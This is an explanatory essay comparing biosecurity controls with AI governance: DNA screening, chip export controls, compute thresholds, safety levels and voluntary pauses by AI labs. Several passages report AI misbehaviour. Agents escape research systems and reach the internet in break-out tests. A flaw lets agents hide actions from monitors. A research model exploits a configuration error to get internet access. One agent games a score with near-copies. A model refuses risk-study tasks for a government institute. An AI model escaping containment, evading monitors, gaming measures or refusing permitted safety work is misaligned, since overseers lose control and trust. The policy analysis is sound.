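An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. Each agent aimed at a single measure, so a score above 100 per cent does not mean that it built a better tool. For the two public tools, the agents may also have reused code from their training data. One agent scored about as well as the original RFdiffusion3, but only by returning near-copies of known structures.

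Keeping a simple tool private therefore gives it little protection once a paper describes it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this could undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool closed. But the agents always had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have rebuilt the tools without it. If anything, the experiment suggests that protecting the data is more promising than protecting the code.

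Data limits have serious drawbacks too. Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, vaccine researchers need many of the same measurements, and a database in another country might stay open. The American policy contains no such limits.

### Control the models or the materials?

People who favour controls on AI models point out that a developer can simultaneously change what millions of users are able to do, before any of them orders any materials. Those who would focus on physical materials reply that a plan harms nobody until someone carries it out, and that a DNA supplier can refuse an order whether the advice behind it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

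| Situation | Controls on models | Controls on materials |
|---|---|---|
| A novice asks a company's chatbot for help | Can refuse, or close the account | Apply only when the novice tries to buy something |
| Someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards | Little effect after release | Still apply |
| An expert works without AI | No effect | Still apply |
| Someone orders an AI-designed sequence | Can limit access to the design tool | May miss the sequence |
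| Someone uses an older benchtop synthesizer | Can refuse advice | No supplier sees the sequence |

Supporters of model controls have to concede that safeguards can let sensitive information through and also block legitimate research. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models. But Claude Fable 5, released a year later, refused to attempt the tool-rebuilding tasks even for a government institute studying the risk.

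Material controls are limited because many suppliers do not screen and software may not recognise a new design. Some leaders of AI developers nevertheless support these controls and signed the June 2026 letter asking for mandatory DNA screening.

According to Hindustan Times, RAND thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the same people get past both. Suppose model safeguards turn away half of those who intend harm and DNA screening stops 72 per cent of attempts, as in the earlier calculation. If the two were unrelated, 14 people in every 100 would get through. But someone persistent enough to find an unguarded model is also more likely to look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the real number would probably be higher.

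## What do these arrangements imply for governing AI?

Controls on AI models and on DNA orders can work together to prevent biological misuse. Some people want to go further and govern AI itself the way governments have tried to govern dangerous biology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The letter argued that society had paused other technologies before, including human cloning, heritable genome editing and gain-of-function research.

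Those precedents are weaker for AI than they look. The White House could stop American gain-of-function research in 2014 because it controlled the funding, and few patients lost anything when doctors declined to edit embryos. An AI developer that stopped training would lose customers to its rivals, and no public funder could make it stop.

*The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) reviews 204 sources and examines the idea that most or all AI development should immediately come under the rules for dual-use research. Those rules would suit the specialised tools that design proteins and genomes, since universities build many of them and already have committees that review biology projects. They would suit general models less well, because the committees get their authority from federal grants, which the largest developers don't need. Nearly every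 capable model could also help someone do harm, so the dual-use label would not help a committee decide which ones to examine.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject policies of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments would struggle to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that doing so would leave society dependent on a few companies' defences. They prefer making society more resilient to misuse. The biological equivalent is spending on vaccines and hospitals, which Gigi Gronvall also wants. Their argument is strong for models that anyone can already download but weaker for the largest new models, which few companies can afford to train. A country can also do both, improving its hospitals while restricting dangerous materials.

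### Where the two fields differ

| | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Microbes multiply, but someone must grow, store and transport them | A trained model is a file |
| Generality | An experiment usually has one purpose and a few foreseeable hazards | One model can write software, explain laboratory methods and operate other programs |
| Concentration | Many laboratories; about 200 makers of gene-length DNA | A handful of companies train the strongest models |
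| Commercial stakes | Few products depend on the most dangerous experiments | Developers depend on selling stronger models |
| Taboo | A treaty against use since 1925 and against possession since 1975 | Governments openly compete to lead |

Keeping an inventory does little to protect microbes, as Harris warned, and even less to protect AI. If a large model takes up one terabyte, a thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours, and the owner would still have the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Running the copy would take expensive computers, but far fewer than training the model took.

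AI is easier to govern, at least for now, because its development is concentrated in a few companies. An inspector could see most of the work on the strongest models by visiting five or six of them, whereas the world's risky biology is spread across many more laboratories.

### Chips in place of DNA suppliers

DNA synthesis is an imperfect chokepoint because many companies supply DNA and some laboratories make their own on benchtop machines. The supply of advanced AI chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest features. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so it would be hard to hide.

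The United States already uses this chokepoint against China. However, Chinese companies could still use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries' data centres, a gap that resembles the one left by benchtop synthesizers. In November 2026 the United States moved to close it. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

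A DNA supplier can read the sequence in an order and refuse a dangerous one, but a chip seller can judge only the customer, because the same chip can be used to run a translation service or plan cyberattacks. In this respect, chip controls are closer to the Australia Group's export licences than to DNA screening. A company that rents out computing power can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It could report an unusually large job by an unknown customer, but it would often not know what the job was for. The largest developers can avoid this check by using their own data centres.

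Chokepoints also tend to weaken with time. Harris describes how biological controls once focused on equipment that relatively few countries had, before gene synthesis machines became widely available. The same could happen with chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. Smuggling could shorten that delay, and the American government is investigating one possible case (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

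Chip controls can slow a rival and give governments time to agree on other rules, but they do much less about a model that someone has already trained and released.

### Public money in a private industry

American research agencies can restrict a university's experiments because the university needs their money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, get their money elsewhere. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), more than nine times the $8.75 billion that Congress gave the National Science Foundation for the year. A threat to withdraw research grants would have little effect on such a company.

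The government is also a customer, however, and the DNA screening policy shows how a purchasing rule can influence private suppliers. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, $1 billion of it from federal agencies, and the agencies will buy only from companies that accept outside audits. If audit delays reduce its other sales by 2 per cent, it loses $780 million, which is less than its federal revenue, so it has reason to comply. If the reduction is 3 per cent, it loses $1.17 billion and would do better to give up the government's business. In this example, a purchasing rule could get the developer to accept an audit but not a long pause.

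Funding conditions would work better for biological design tools. ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, two of the tools that coding agents tried to rebuild in the British study, came from a laboratory at the University of Washington. A public funder could require such laboratories to keep the most hazardous training data in secure systems.

### Compute, capability and outcome

The United States no longer defines dangerous research by a list of agents. By Harris's count, the Australia Group's export controls grew from 53 human and animal pathogens in 1992 to 90 by early 2016, but even a list that long cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet.

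The closest equivalent to such a list in AI is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company can estimate this number before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the rule applies. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through.

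On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on what an American AI law should contain. It discusses two ways to slow the development of the strongest models, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of a UA.News article. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models, or forbid them to train or release models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let a government agency set the levels.

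OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar system the same day, in which the limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would rise as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity as a rough measure of intelligence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number is better. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, on average, has a perplexity of four.

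OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. One possible reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in four. The first treats the word as one piece and scores four. The second splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of one in two, and scores two. The second model's lower score makes it look better, though both predicted the word equally well.

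Perplexity also does not measure danger. Tests of outcomes, such as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, come closer to measuring it, but they are harder to apply, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

AI models are general-purpose, which makes their risks harder to assess in advance than those of most biology experiments. Before a virologist starts work, reviewers can ask whether her experiment might produce any of the seven outcomes in the American policy. A developer cannot fully predict which abilities a model will have before training it, and users may discover more after its release. Regulators could use the amount of computing to decide which companies have to test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. The EU's proposed Biotech Act similarly combines a list of pathogens with a test of what a sequence does.

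A compute threshold would also help answer the objection that regulation favours big companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. Small DNA suppliers face the same disadvantage. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the threshold should be. If regulators set it too high, they would miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

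### From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

Laboratories sort their work with microbes into four biosafety levels. At the first, a student can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench, and at the fourth, researchers handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or cabinets. This system keeps harmless work inexpensive. Anthropic adapted the idea for its AI safety levels in 2023 and has revised the policy several times since. Models that could help cause a catastrophe need stronger protection against theft and misuse than weaker models do.

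A laboratory can usually choose the right biosafety level before it starts work, because doctors already know how the microbe infects people, but an AI developer has to build a model to find out what it can do. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally and before they release it. The early assessments would depend partly on predictions based on older models.

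Biosafety levels also protect the public by keeping microbes inside the building, whereas a company trains an AI model so that millions of people outside can use it. Safeguards on a released model therefore have to work while people are using it. Preventing theft of a model is more like laboratory containment, and Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers.

An AI model may escape containment even if the company never releases it. A microbe can escape by accident, such as through a torn glove, but a model may also search for a way out. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired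 the flaws and said that no agent had found an easy route out that its monitors would miss. A containment level for AI would therefore need regular break-out tests, using models at least as capable as the ones it contains.

The two systems also differ in who checks them. A university committee reviews a scientist's choice of biosafety level, and federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents. Anthropic writes its own levels, decides which one applies and can reword them, as it did with CB-2. Outside reviewers have begun to examine AI companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier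 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Pausing before anyone is sure

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the strongest AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within hours. Two of the laboratories have since paused some of their work.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Who ends it |
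|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | An international meeting |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much stronger new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days for each model | A regulator could extend it |

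OpenAI stopped after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. It is using the time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue.

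Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance with the pause on recombinant DNA either, but the biologists who agreed to it had less to gain by cheating.

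Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If rivals keep working at full speed, a six-week pause would use up about a ninth to a quarter of such a lead over China, and a 90-day delay about a quarter to a half.

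*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies that agree to delay their products might break antitrust rules, whereas biologists could agree to stop an experiment without raising that concern. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A pause required by law would avoid the antitrust risk and also bind companies that had not volunteered.

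The companies may have less to lose from a slowdown than they suggest. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argues that one could benefit them because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

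Employees have made a stronger demand. According to an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. These employees know the systems and may own shares, so, like the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria, they are arguing partly against their own interests. But the report does not give the number of employees who hold these views or describe their evidence.

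Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, also says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that short delays are not enough. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

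Lifland and Anthropic want a pause for different purposes. A company can repair known security flaws in six weeks, but it is unlikely to solve an open scientific problem in that time. Lifland's pause has no foreseeable end, unlike the 1974 pause, so it is closer to the agreement not to build mirror organisms. The difference is that companies and governments badly want what Lifland's pause would require them to give up. His plan therefore depends on each country being able to check that the other has stopped.

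### Promises without inspection

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a weapons programme that, by Harris's estimate, employed about 65,000 people at its peak. In theory, a secret AI project could involve far fewer people.

American AI companies have so far made only promises too. On 29 September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By the end of November there was still no new law or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. Amodei now says only a law can make every company comply. He wants independent examiners to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do in banks. If Congress gave these examiners the right to report to the government, they could provide some of the verification that the biological treaty lacks.

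Promises between the United States and China are even vaguer. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House announcement did not include a starting date for the incident channel, the conditions that would trigger its use or the information the two sides would share.

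In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. The International Health Regulations impose a similar duty during outbreaks, but with no penalty for reporting late.

After meeting in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The understanding could start a taboo, but neither side has defined what counts as human involvement.

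The taboo on biological weapons has partly substituted for inspections. No government openly defends having such weapons, so even the Soviet Union had to hide its programme and risk exposure. AI has no such stigma. Trump calls it "almost completely good" and says he is proud that the United States leads the world in it. The United States would also sacrifice more by giving up advanced AI than it did by giving up biological weapons in 1969. An AI agreement could rely less on shame and self-interest than the biological treaty does, so it would need stronger verification.

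Some of that verification may be easier for AI than for biology. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and measure its electricity use without learning much about a company's products. They would struggle to tell what the chips were computing, just as visitors struggle to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, so an agreement that limited the amount of computing would be easier to check than one that banned harmful purposes. Inspections under either agreement would miss a stolen copy of a model running on a few ordinary servers.

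### Fifteen months

The White House published its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline of early August 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the month of the missed deadline. METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 214 minutes. By March 2026, when the DNA policy was still eight months away, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on the same measure, about four and a half times as long.

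METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because of the limits of its current tasks, so this measure was of little use from about halfway through the delay. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version, which requires an 80 per cent success rate, was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate it would increase roughly twelvefold in fifteen months, though no test has confirmed such an increase. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the figures provide little evidence about whether a novice could make a virus, and they do not mean that the DNA policy was twelve times as outdated when it appeared.

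A fixed capability level written into an AI law could quickly become outdated. NTI wants DNA screening rules reviewed every two years, but even that would be too slow for AI. If the British estimate held, the measure of AI ability would double more than five times between reviews. Congress could instead set general duties and let an agency adjust the technical thresholds, with a new assessment whenever a company trained a substantially stronger model.

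During the delay over DNA screening, suppliers were also unsure which rules applied. An AI law could avoid that uncertainty by keeping each standard in force until the agency replaced it. The agency would still need enough money and skilled staff to do the assessments.
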